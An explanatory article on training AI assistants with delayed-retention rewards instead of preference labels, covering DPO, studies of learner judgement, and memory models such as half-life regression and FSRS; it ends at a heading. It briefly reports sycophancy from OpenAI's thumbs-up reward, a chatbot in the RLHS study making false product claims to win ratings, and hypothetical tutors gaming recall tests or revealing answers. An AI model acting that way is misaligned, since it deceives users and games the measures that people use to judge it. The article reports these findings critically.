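# Training AI assistants on what people remember instead of what they prefer

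## What does it mean to train an assistant on retention instead of preference?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next. After its first training, on an enormous body of text, such a model does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that received the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with scraps of unrelated web text. Developers have to turn such a model into one that answers questions well, which depends partly on things nobody can write down as rules, such as tone, length and how much to explain. For these, they have relied on preference labels, which are people's judgements that one answer is better than another.

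Developers could instead reward an assistant for retention, meaning what its users can still recall or do after a delay. If someone asks for an explanation, the reward would depend on whether they remember it some weeks later. Training would then favour the explanations that people remember over the ones they liked when they read them.

### From a preference label to a trained assistant

For example, a user learning French might ask what *avocat* means. In answer A, the assistant says, "Lawyer. It can also mean avocado." In answer B, the assistant points to the English word "advocate", asks the user to guess, confirms the guess and then asks for a sentence using *avocat*.

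*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Developers fine-tune the model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and a labeller picks one. Suppose the labeller picks A, which is short and does what the user asked.

A pile of such choices is not yet something to optimise. Training needs a reward, a number that it pushes the assistant to increase. So developers fit a second model, the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula ties the scores to the labeller's choices:

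$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers A, and it depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 0.73, the same as for scores of 12 and 11. To fit the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. A gap of 1 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31 and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 1.31, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly influence its scores most.

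Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In full, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, the KL term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty matters because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on. The labeller is no longer involved at this stage, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

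Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any given reward, the best possible assistant has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

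The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the assistant's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

One step on the *avocat* pair widens the gap between A and B in A's favour. (In practice, according to Lambert, both probabilities often fall and the rejected answer's falls further.)

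Preference labels are only one of the signals used to train assistants. Many of these labels now come from other language models acting as judges, and for mathematics or code, developers can reward answers that are verifiably correct. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. A retention reward would most likely be added to such a mixture, at least at first.

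### The retention loop

In retention training, the assistant gives the learner one of the two answers, say B, and nobody is asked which is better. Two weeks later, the learner has to say what *avocat* means without the assistant or a dictionary. The interval between the teaching and the test is called the horizon. Answer B gets a reward of 1 if the learner is right and 0 if the learner is wrong. Over many learners and words, training makes the assistant give more of the kinds of answer that people remember.

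Training on retention changes the data much more than the optimisation. In the reinforcement learning objective, $r(x,y)$ now stands for the probability that a learner who received answer $y$ passes the test at the chosen horizon, and the penalty for drifting is unchanged. A labeller can read A and B side by side, but a learner can meet *avocat* for the first time only once, so each learner can test only one answer and comparisons have to be made between different people. Suppose 60% of learners remember the word after B and 50% after A. If we randomly pair learners from the two groups, only B's learner remembers in 30% of pairs, only A's does in 20%, and the rest are ties. Two in five of the pairs that aren't ties therefore favour the worse answer, and a ten-point difference is already a generous assumption for one explanation of one word.

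The most similar method in assistant training collects feedback after the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot advises a customer who cannot see the products' features. The customer either buys something or leaves, and a purchase that fails the customer's requirement scores −1 in true utility. When the team trained the small open model Llama-2-7B on ratings given right after the conversation, the ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had started making false claims, such as that televisions had 8K resolution. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, both ratings and true utility rose. Most of the customers and raters were language models, though a study with human participants had results in the same direction. A retention reward goes further by replacing the rating with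 the outcome itself.

### Why the test has to wait

A test at the end of the conversation would measure performance rather than learning, though it would be far easier to run than a later one. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of several decades of experiments, defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in knowledge or behaviour that can be observed during or immediately after practice. It defines learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer.

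In a 1981 study by Bloom and Shuell, some high-school students studied French vocabulary for 30 minutes on one day, while others studied it for 10 minutes on each of three consecutive days. The two groups scored virtually the same on a test right after the last session, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study recalled more. A reward based on the immediate test would not have trained an assistant to choose one schedule over the other.

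Sometimes an early test favours the worse teaching method. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), also in the review, taught people to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group practised each kind in a block and the other got the problems mixed up. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. A reward based on scores at the end of practice would have trained a tutor to use blocked practice. Plenty of teaching helps at both points, but the choice of when to test can decide which method scores higher, and nobody can tell from the early scores alone whether it does.

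Pan and Bjork (2020) discuss retention over weeks, months and years, and distinguish it from transfer, the ability to apply knowledge in situations unlike those in which it was taught. A learner may match *avocat* to "lawyer" on a quiz and still fail to recognize the word in a newspaper. A reward based on the quiz would measure only retention.

### Retention is not user return

App developers use "retention" differently, to mean the share of users who come back to the product, which is better called user return. Assistant companies also watch user return. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), for example, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI also acknowledges that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

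Rewarding an assistant when users return could conflict with helping them remember. A learner who forgets *avocat* has to ask again, so the reward could favor answers that people forget. But a learner who notices real progress may also come back for more words, in which case return and memory would improve together. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and until it is answered, figures on user return cannot replace a memory test.

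### Three places the number could come from

The most direct source is a real delayed test, as in the loop above, but it is slow and depends on learners turning up to take it.

Educational platforms can avoid the wait by estimating learning from review logs, which record when a learner was tested on each item and whether they recalled it. Any model that turns learner data into an estimate of learning may be called an outcome model. Half-life regression, for example, uses a learner's review history to predict how likely they are to recall a word at a given time, and knowledge tracing uses a series of answers to estimate whether a learner has mastered a skill. After a few practice questions on *avocat*, such a model might estimate a 0.7 chance of recall in two weeks, and training could use that estimate immediately. But the estimate depends only on the model's inputs. If those are dates and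 right-or-wrong results, answers A and B earn the same reward whenever they lead to matching logs, however differently they explain the word.

A simulated student is a language model that plays the learner. It reads the explanation and takes a test, and the test score is the reward. Researchers have already trained tutors this way. The simulation removes the problem of comparing different people, because the developer can have the same "student" learn *avocat* from scratch any number of times. But the language model already knows what *avocat* means, so it has to pretend not to know the word, then to learn it, and then to forget it over two weeks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutoring systems built on language models, lists fake confusion and leaked competence among the recurring hazards. It also cites comparisons which found that simulated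 students differ from real learners in the errors they make and in how they learn.

The protection that Liang and colleagues found in simulated outcomes also does not carry over to retention. Their argument requires the simulator's beliefs about the world to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer. That condition is easy to meet when the outcome depends on a television's resolution. With retention, the outcome is the explanation's effect on the learner, so the simulator has to read the explanation to predict it, and a persuasive but useless explanation can sway that prediction.

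### A combination of two fields, and what stands in its way

The proposal joins educational measurement, which has long tested people after a delay, to assistant training, which has mostly asked them what they like. There is little evidence yet from the overlap. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in real people and a single one reached their criterion of transfer or delayed retention. (Many of the other studies never set out to show that anyone learned.)

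A major developer has at least stated the ambition. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) announced a set of measures that follow the same learner over time, including how accurately the learner remembers content from earlier conversations, and a mechanism to "improve models based on those outcomes". As of March 2026, the company and its partners were studying the measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The announcement names written instructions as the way to change the model, and doesn't describe using recall as a training reward. In an earlier OpenAI trial with over 300 college students, those offered ChatGPT's study mode scored roughly 15% higher on exams in microeconomics, but there was no distinguishable difference in neuroscience. OpenAI concluded that what matters is whether such gains last.

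Confounding, delay and gaming make it hard to turn this idea into a working system. Confounding means that something other than the explanation produced the result. The learner who remembers *avocat* may have had a French lesson the next morning. Or they may be a keen student, and if keen students ask for longer explanations, long explanations will look effective whether or not they are.

Delay is a problem even with perfect tests. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, so a result that takes three months to arrive may well describe an assistant that no longer exists. Some questions in OpenAI's research programme on learning may take years to answer, so the company plans to combine long studies with shorter ones that give earlier signals, according to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*.

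A memory test can be gamed, as the thumbs-up episode illustrated. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. An assistant rewarded when the learner answers the two-week question correctly could simply remind them of the answer on day thirteen.

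## Do people prefer the help that teaches them most?

Training on retention costs more than training on preference labels, and the extra cost makes sense only if the two methods produce different assistants. If learners reliably preferred the explanations they would later remember, developers could keep using preference labels. The evidence suggests that learners often can't tell which help teaches them most, though much of this evidence comes from tests taken within minutes of the teaching.

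### Memory aids for 45 students

In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, Balepur and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of label while training SMART, a language model that writes keyword mnemonics. These tie a hard word to an easier one that sounds like it. For *benevolent*, the keyword might be "benefit", with the explanation that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. The hard words came from preparation lists for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam.

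The team fine-tuned Llama-2-70B, an open model, on 889 mnemonics that users of a public website had written and voted on. This first version of the model generated five mnemonics for each of 1,000 new words. For each word, the team kept two mnemonics that the model was likely to produce and that shared few words with each other.

Students studied with these pairs in a flashcard app, where they saw a word and typed its definition. After a wrong answer, the student saw one of the two mnemonics, rated it from 1 to 5 and got the card again later. After a right answer, the student saw both and voted for the one that would help more. The app also counted the turns each student needed to get the word right. The winner of a pair could therefore be the mnemonic with the higher average rating, the one with more votes, or the one that got students to the right answer in fewer turns.

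Over three months, 45 students supplied 2,684 labels: 1,693 votes, 389 ratings and 602 turn counts. The team calls all three "preferences", but a turn count isn't anyone's judgement. The team checked how often two kinds of label gave the same winner, leaving out ties.

| Labels compared | Pairs | Share with the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and ratings | 80 | 0.675 |
| Ratings and turn counts | 73 | 0.507 |
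| Votes and turn counts | 59 | 0.407 |

Students' votes and ratings agreed moderately with each other, but neither predicted which mnemonic taught faster. Votes went to the slower mnemonic more often than the faster one, though with 59 pairs, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in ten. The correlation between a student's rating of a mnemonic and the number of turns that student needed to learn with it was −0.06. If students could judge what helped them learn, it would have been strongly negative.

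The samples are small, and the turn counts are noisy. Each pair of mnemonics had about 3.5 turn counts on average, or roughly two students per mnemonic, so one quick learner could decide the winner. This noise pulls agreement towards 0.5 even when students judge well. The votes also came from students who had just answered correctly, and some of them may have already known the word.

More importantly, a turn count measures how quickly students learn within a study session, not how long they remember. Nobody tested the students on these words weeks later, and a mnemonic that took fewer turns might have led to worse recall by then, as blocked practice did.

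### How the labels became a training signal

The team wanted mnemonics that students both liked and learned from, so it merged the three kinds of label in a Bayesian model. The model gives each mnemonic a hidden effectiveness $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start, and assumes that $\theta$ influences all the data. For the turn counts, the chance of getting the word right on any one turn is

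$$p = \sigma(\alpha\,\theta + \beta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the model estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the data. The number of turns then follows a geometric distribution with an average of $1/p$, so a mnemonic with $p = 0.5$ takes two turns on average and one with $p = 0.25$ takes four.

Votes depend on $\theta$ through a similar formula with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which gives a strength $p_A$ or $p_B$ to each mnemonic. A third number, $\tau$, stands for the pull of a tie:

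$$P(\text{vote for } A) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + \tau}$$

With strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 and a $\tau$ of 0.1, for example, A gets 60% of the votes, B gets 30% and the rest are ties. Ratings depend on $\theta$ in a similar way. Fitting the model finds the values of $\theta$ that best explain the votes, ratings and turns together. The mnemonic with the higher $\theta$ then becomes the chosen answer in the DPO loss, and the other becomes the rejected one.

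Learning contributed little to this signal. Votes covered 460 pairs and turn counts only 170, and the merged label nearly always matched the votes when the votes were clear. To compare the two as training signals, the team had to add pairs with only two votes, which raised the disagreement between them to 20%. In effect, the team trained SMART mostly on votes and used the other labels to settle close cases.

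GPT-4 then judged the results on 500 new words. It preferred the fine-tuned model to the original Llama with ten examples in its prompt by 76% to 11%, and the DPO version to the fine-tuned one by 29% to 18%. The rest were ties. When the same pairs were used for training, GPT-4 found no real difference between merged labels and votes alone (19% to 21%). Merging helped because it supplied a winner for 129 pairs where the vote had tied or was missing, on top of 348 with a clear vote. The model trained on this larger set won by 28% to 18%. Two mnemonics researchers also rated samples for 50 words. They rated SMART about level with GPT-4, and a freelance writer above both.

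All of these are judgements of quality. The team had checked GPT-4's judgements against website users' votes, and the two agreed 80% of the time. The team didn't test whether students learned faster with the final model. The SMART study is an early example of putting a learning measure into DPO, but it doesn't show whether doing so makes a model teach better.

### When better teaching feels worse

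Noisy labels might explain near-chance agreement, but a reversal is harder to explain that way. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues found a reversal in two introductory physics courses at Harvard (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019). They randomly split the students into two groups for two classes. In the class on static equilibrium, one group had active learning and the other had a lecture, and the groups swapped for the class on fluids. Both versions used the same slides and handouts. In the active version, students tried each problem in small groups before seeing the solution, while in the lecture the instructor solved it for them.

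At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by an author who had not seen the teaching materials. Across 149 students, active learning raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile of the lecture group. But active learning also lowered the feeling of learning by 0.56 standard deviations, so training an assistant on those ratings would have favored lecturing.

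The researchers attribute much of this to fluency, the ease with which a lesson flows. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively also felt they had learned more (by 0.51 standard deviations), and they mostly took effective teaching to mean clear and smooth teaching. Beginners have little besides fluency to judge their learning by, and students who knew more physics judged theirs better. This is a problem for AI assistants because they write fluently about almost anything, and users often ask them for help precisely because they are beginners.

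The reversal doesn't happen everywhere. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, found that students felt they learned more in the active sessions. It suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at evaluating their learning, although prior academic performance within the group made no difference. Students' feelings about active learning can also change. After a Harvard instructor spent 20 minutes early in a course explaining why it feels hard, over 65% of students later reported that their view of it had improved during the semester. The original Harvard test came minutes after the survey, so it doesn't show which class students would have remembered better a month later.

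### Decades of rating teachers

Student evaluations are in a sense preference labels on teaching, and universities have collected them for a long time. The best way to check them is a multisection study, in which different teachers teach parallel sections of one course and all the students take the same final exam. If students can recognise good teaching, sections that rate their teachers higher should have higher exam scores. A much-cited 1981 review by Cohen put the correlation between ratings and scores at 0.43.

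*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) collected 97 of these studies and found an average correlation of 0.23. But many of the studies had ten sections or fewer, and some of those reported correlations around 0.9, while the large studies found little. This is the pattern to expect if journals tend to publish small studies only when the results are striking. Correcting for this possible bias lowered the correlation to 0.12, which means ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in exam scores. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier ability or knowledge, the average correlation was 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the same correction lowered it to −0.06.

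So students' ratings of teachers carry almost no information about how much a class learned, which is a milder result than the Harvard reversal. One possible reason is that teachers who share a syllabus and an exam differ little in how much they teach. If so, training an assistant on people's ratings would face the same problem, because two answers from the same model to the same question usually differ even less.

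### Ratings of AI tutors

Few studies of AI tutors have collected ratings and test results that can be compared. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) measured learning in a UK classroom trial of Google's LearnLM, but only 27 students answered the survey. In a study that does allow the comparison, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), the help that people rated higher also taught them more. People had a maths lesson with an AI tutor, AI "peers", both or neither, and then took a test without help. They got about 42% right with neither, 48% with the peers, 59% with the tutor and 65% with both. They also rated the tutor above the peers on competence, warmth, helpfulness and trustworthiness. People can evidently recognise when a tutor helps much more than a classmate does, but labelling preferences requires a finer distinction, between two answers that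 both look competent.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of distinction in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, though they measured success on a task. Their 126 users answered 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans from language models. Before each question, users chose which of two plans they thought would help them more, then received one at random. The team scored the plans on how accurately and quickly people solved the question, adjusting for each user's skill. The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions. For six reward models, the corresponding figures ranged from 50.7% to 60%.

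Users did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had picked, so averaging apparently wasn't hiding knowledge of what suited them personally. They favoured plans with fewer steps, but in maths the number of steps made no detectable difference to success. Only about seven people used each plan, so some of the mismatch is again noise. But a labeller who predicts what a stranger will remember in two weeks has a harder job than these users, who were predicting something that would happen within three minutes.

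Asking people to rate help after they have used it creates a different problem, because their ratings may depend more on whether the help worked than on how well it taught. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, analysed 3,869 student ratings of two AI tutors in a programming course at Berkeley. Students gave higher ratings when they had used the feedback in their next attempt and when the fix had worked. Most measures of teaching quality, such as whether the tutor located the mistake, had little connection with the ratings. This is partly because the top option on the rating form was "helpful, all fixed". When students used feedback from the newer tutor, they applied it successfully 79% of the time if it revealed the answer and 53% of the time if it didn't, probably because they copied the answer. Feedback that revealed the answer did not get significantly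 higher ratings, and the study did not test learning, but a tutor rewarded for immediate fixes could earn more reward by revealing answers.

A simple remedy would be to ask people "Which taught you more?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried one chatbot that asked them questions and another that gave long explanations. More of them preferred the explanations, by 21 to 13, but more said they learned more from the chatbot that asked questions. The two answers matched for only 39% of participants, so changing the question could give developers quite different training data. Whether that data would be better is less clear, since the Harvard students were asked about their learning and got it backwards.

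People don't always dislike more demanding help. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners with a Socratic AI tutor, which leads them with questions, spent 13.3 minutes on practice that took others about 7. Yet they reported less frustration than learners who got explanations (by 0.39 standard deviations) and felt the work was less of a burden. Preference labels would therefore not have counted against that tutor.

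Replacing the human labeller with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that language-model judges rated highly gave human learners no advantage over working alone. Short explanations by experts did help the learners who started out stronger. The judging criteria didn't penalise complexity, and the model's explanations were longer and more elaborate than the experts'.

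### What a memory test misses

One of SMART's mnemonics linked *obtuse* to "abuse" and suggested that people who suffer abuse are slow to understand. It got a rating of 1 and no votes. The student who studied with it learned the word in a single turn, so it looked excellent by turn count alone. One student's result is weak evidence that the mnemonic worked, and it would be unacceptable even if it did.

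A memory test can miss false information in the same way. A learner who remembers that *avocat* means "lawyer" may also remember something untrue that the assistant added about French courts, and would still get full marks on a vocabulary test. A labeller might object if they know the claim is false or find out. In a cybersecurity course, 293 students rated an AI tutor at the end of the semester, and *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) attributes the poor ratings to real limits of the tutor, which students found less useful on harder modules. By contrast, users in the plan experiment judged the plans before trying them, and on one maths question they all chose a tidy plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct one with a redundant last step. Ratings seem more useful for finding errors after people have had to rely on the help.

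People also abandon help they find unpleasant, and then it can't teach them much. If only those who stay take the delayed test, the scores may look fine despite the dropouts. Balepur, Shu and colleagues have doubts about preferences, but they warn that optimising for helpfulness alone would be paternalistic.

This is a good reason to keep preference labels, though perhaps not to combine them with learning measurements into a single effectiveness score, as SMART did. An offensive mnemonic can still get a high score that way if it teaches fast enough. A developer could instead use ratings to rule out unacceptable answers, then choose among the rest by measured learning.

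## How is memory estimated from review logs?

A developer who wants to choose answers by how much people learn from them could use the review logs of language apps and flashcard programs instead of running a new test for each answer. Researchers fit memory models to these logs to predict the probability that a learner will recall an item at a given time. Schedulers now use these predictions to decide which item a learner should review and when. A developer could also use them to reward an assistant, provided they are accurate and depend on how the assistant explained the item.

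### Half-life regression

Duolingo, a language-learning app, shows its students strength meters for what they have learned. A simple rule originally set the meters, and students complained that they were inaccurate. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, replaced the rule with half-life regression. Their model starts from the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the nineteenth century:

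$$p = 2^{-\Delta/h}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of recalling a word, $\Delta$ is the lag (the number of days since the learner last practised it) and $h$ is the half-life. The probability is 1 when the lag is zero, one half when the lag equals the half-life, and a quarter when the lag is twice the half-life.

Half-lives differ between learners and words, so the model estimates each one from a list of features $x$ with weights $\theta$:

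$$\hat h = 2^{\,\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \cdots}$$

Because the sum is in the exponent, changing a feature multiplies the half-life by some factor instead of adding days to it. Raising a feature by one doubles the half-life if the feature's weight is 1 and halves it if the weight is −1.

Three of the features count how often the learner has seen the word, got it right and got it wrong. Settles and Meeder used the square roots of these counts, which worked better. About 20,000 other features each stand for one word form, such as *étant* (French for "being"), and are 1 for the word in question and 0 otherwise. There is also a constant.

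Duolingo's old rule was a version of the Leitner system, which sorts flashcards into boxes that the learner reviews every 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days. A right answer moves a card to the next box and a wrong answer moves it back. Half-life regression gives the same result if right answers have a weight of 1, wrong answers have a weight of −1 and everything else has a weight of 0. If a student had got *étant* right five times and wrong once, the half-life of their memory of the word would be $2^{5-1} = 16$ days. Settles and Meeder instead fitted the weights to the data.

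The fitted weights for word forms mostly make sense. *Visite*, which looks like its English translation, got 0.94, and *fallait*, a past form of an irregular verb, got −0.91. So with the same practice history, the model's half-life for *visite* is about 3.6 times as long as for *fallait*. Duolingo later dropped these word weights, partly because students complained that some words seemed to fade however often they practised.

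The counts don't record when earlier practice took place. Five right answers in one afternoon give the same half-life as five spread over a month, even though the spacing effect is among the best-supported findings in memory research. A reward from this model would not reflect the advantage that Bloom and Shuell's students got from studying French on three days instead of one.

### From a session to a half-life

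To fit the weights, Settles and Meeder minimised a loss with three terms, summed over all the practice sessions in the log:

$$(p - \hat p)^2 + \alpha\,(h - \hat h)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $p$ is the share of a word's exercises that the learner got right in one session, and $\hat p$ is the model's prediction. The third term keeps the weights small, so that the model doesn't fit accidents in the data. The middle term compares half-lives, but nobody can observe a half-life directly. Settles and Meeder calculated one from each session by solving the forgetting curve for $h$:

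$$h = \frac{-\Delta}{\log_2 p}$$

They illustrate the data with one student's sessions on *étant*. The last column applies the formula to each session.

| Days since last practice | Right answers | Recall $p$ | Implied half-life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | infinite |
| 1.7 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | infinite |
| 4.7 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| 13.5 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
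| 2.6 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | infinite |

Recall of 0.5 after 1.7 days gives a half-life of 1.7 days, since $\log_2 0.5 = -1$. Recall of 0.8 after 4.7 days gives a half-life of $4.7 / 0.322$, or about 14.6 days. But a perfect session implies that the student will never forget the word, since $\log_2 1 = 0$ makes the half-life infinite.

A model can't be trained to predict an infinite half-life, so Settles and Meeder limited recall to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and half-lives to between 15 minutes and nine months. Recall of 0.9999 after 0.6 days still implies a half-life of more than 11 years, which the cap cuts to nine months. Any perfect session that comes an hour or more after the previous one hits the cap. This student's targets therefore go from about 274 days to 1.7, back to 274 and then to 14.6, each based on two to five answers.

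These swings dominate the training because errors in half-life can be hundreds of days, while errors in recall are never more than 1. Settles and Meeder set $\alpha$ to 0.01 to compensate, but it wasn't nearly enough. Papoušek reran their published code in *Analysis of Half-life Regression Model Made by Duolingo* (2017) and found that the half-life term made up more than 99.9% of the loss on the test data, with half-life estimates off by 117 days on average.

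However, removing the term made recall predictions much worse, probably because the capped targets push predictions towards 1 and most sessions in the log had perfect or near-perfect recall.

### How good the predictions were

Settles and Meeder tested the model on two weeks of Duolingo data, made up of 12.9 million records, each covering one student's practice of one word in one session. They fitted the weights on the first 90% of the records and predicted recall in the rest. The predictions differed from the actual recall rate by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner rule and 0.175 for always guessing the average recall rate of 0.859.

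This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because average error tends to be low for guesses near the most common result. Predicting perfect recall every time would give an average error of 1 − 0.859 = 0.141, assuming that average recall in the test data was also 0.859. Half-life regression's error was only slightly lower.

A different measure, AUC (the area under the ROC curve), shows how well a model separates remembered words from forgotten ones. It is the probability that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen word that a learner recalled than to a randomly chosen word that a learner forgot. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. Half-life regression scored 0.538, and the Leitner rule scored 0.542. Settles and Meeder attribute the low scores partly to noise and partly to students recalling most words, which left few forgotten words to distinguish.

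Papoušek compared the model with a cruder baseline, each word's average recall rate, which ignores the learner, their practice and the elapsed time. The baseline had an AUC of 0.606. Its mean absolute error was worse than the model's, at 0.171, but its root-mean-square error was better, at 0.269 against 0.291. Papoušek split the data differently but assumed that this made no real difference. Root-mean-square error is more relevant to a reward because predicting the true probability of recall minimizes it. For a word that 70% of learners recall, mean absolute error is lowest when the prediction is 1.

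The model was also poorly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, learners recall about 80% of the words to which it gives an 80% chance of recall. Papoušek found that nearly all of this model's predictions were close to 1, whether or not learners then recalled the word.

AUC measures how well a model ranks reviews by their chance of recall, while calibration measures how closely its predicted probabilities match actual recall rates. Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make its predictions far too low. Always predicting the average recall rate is well calibrated overall, but gives an AUC of only 0.5. A reward needs to rank well so that training favors the better answer. It also needs to be calibrated when a developer weighs it against other rewards, or compares a gain on easy words with a gain on hard ones.

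Researchers can check calibration only on groups of predictions, so the result depends on how they form the groups. Randazzo and Campbell point out in *Formalizing Memory Models* that each prediction has only one yes-or-no outcome, and that the review itself changes the learner's history. The same learner therefore can't repeat the test from the same starting point.

Papoušek also plotted recall against lag and found recall lowest at the shortest lags, probably because learners had only just met those words. Half-life regression can't fit this pattern, since its predicted recall is always 1 at a lag of zero. Most of the lags were short, and most learners had only two or three sessions on a given word, so the data contain little evidence about what people remember after a month.

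Zaidi, Caines and colleagues (2020) improved on the model in *Adaptive Forgetting Curves for Spaced Repetition Language Learning*, using the same Duolingo data. They added features such as a word's complexity and replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. For learners of English, the average error was 0.105, down from 0.130 for a version of the model without word weights. They reported only average error, so it isn't clear how much better the new model was at telling remembered words from forgotten ones.

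Papoušek wondered why the original half-life regression model had no feature for the learner. In *Revisiting Half-Life Regression for Explainable and Personalized Spaced Repetition in Duolingo*, Ilídio, Ghinis and colleagues (2026) added estimates for each learner and each word, and improved the predictions on a range of measures.

### Models that update after every review

Other models also take account of when the earlier reviews happened. Lindsey and colleagues published one of them, DASH, in 2014, two years before half-life regression. The name stands for difficulty, ability and study history, and the model adds up those three things:

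$$p = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty} + \text{study history})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The study-history part counts recent practice in several time windows, so five reviews yesterday and five reviews spread over a month give different predictions.

The DHP model stores a half-life and a difficulty for each word a learner studies, and updates both after every review. Ye, Su and Cao (2022) built it from 220 million records of people learning vocabulary with the app MaiMemo, in *A Stochastic Shortest Path Algorithm for Optimizing Spaced Repetition Scheduling*. The new values depend only on the old ones, the time since the last review and whether the learner remembered the word. A scheduler can therefore simulate future reviews and find the schedule that reaches a long half-life with the least effort. A single answer is weak evidence of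 a learner's half-life, so the team pooled data from many learners on words of similar difficulty.

When the paper appeared, a commenter on Reddit dismissed it as the kind of idea that nobody implements. Ye responded by adapting a simplified version for Anki, a popular flashcard program. That version became the Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler (FSRS), which Anki has included since November 2023.

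FSRS replaces the half-life with stability, usually the number of days until the chance of recall falls to 90%. On Ebbinghaus's curve, a half-life of 10 days corresponds to a stability of about 1.5 days.

The current version, FSRS-7, has 34 weights and tracks two memory traces for each card, one that fades quickly and one that fades slowly, according to *haskell-fsrs* (Corpa, 2026). Its forgetting curve combines two power laws, one for each trace. The fast trace lets it make realistic predictions for reviews minutes apart, which earlier versions could not do.

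### Power-law forgetting and the stability update

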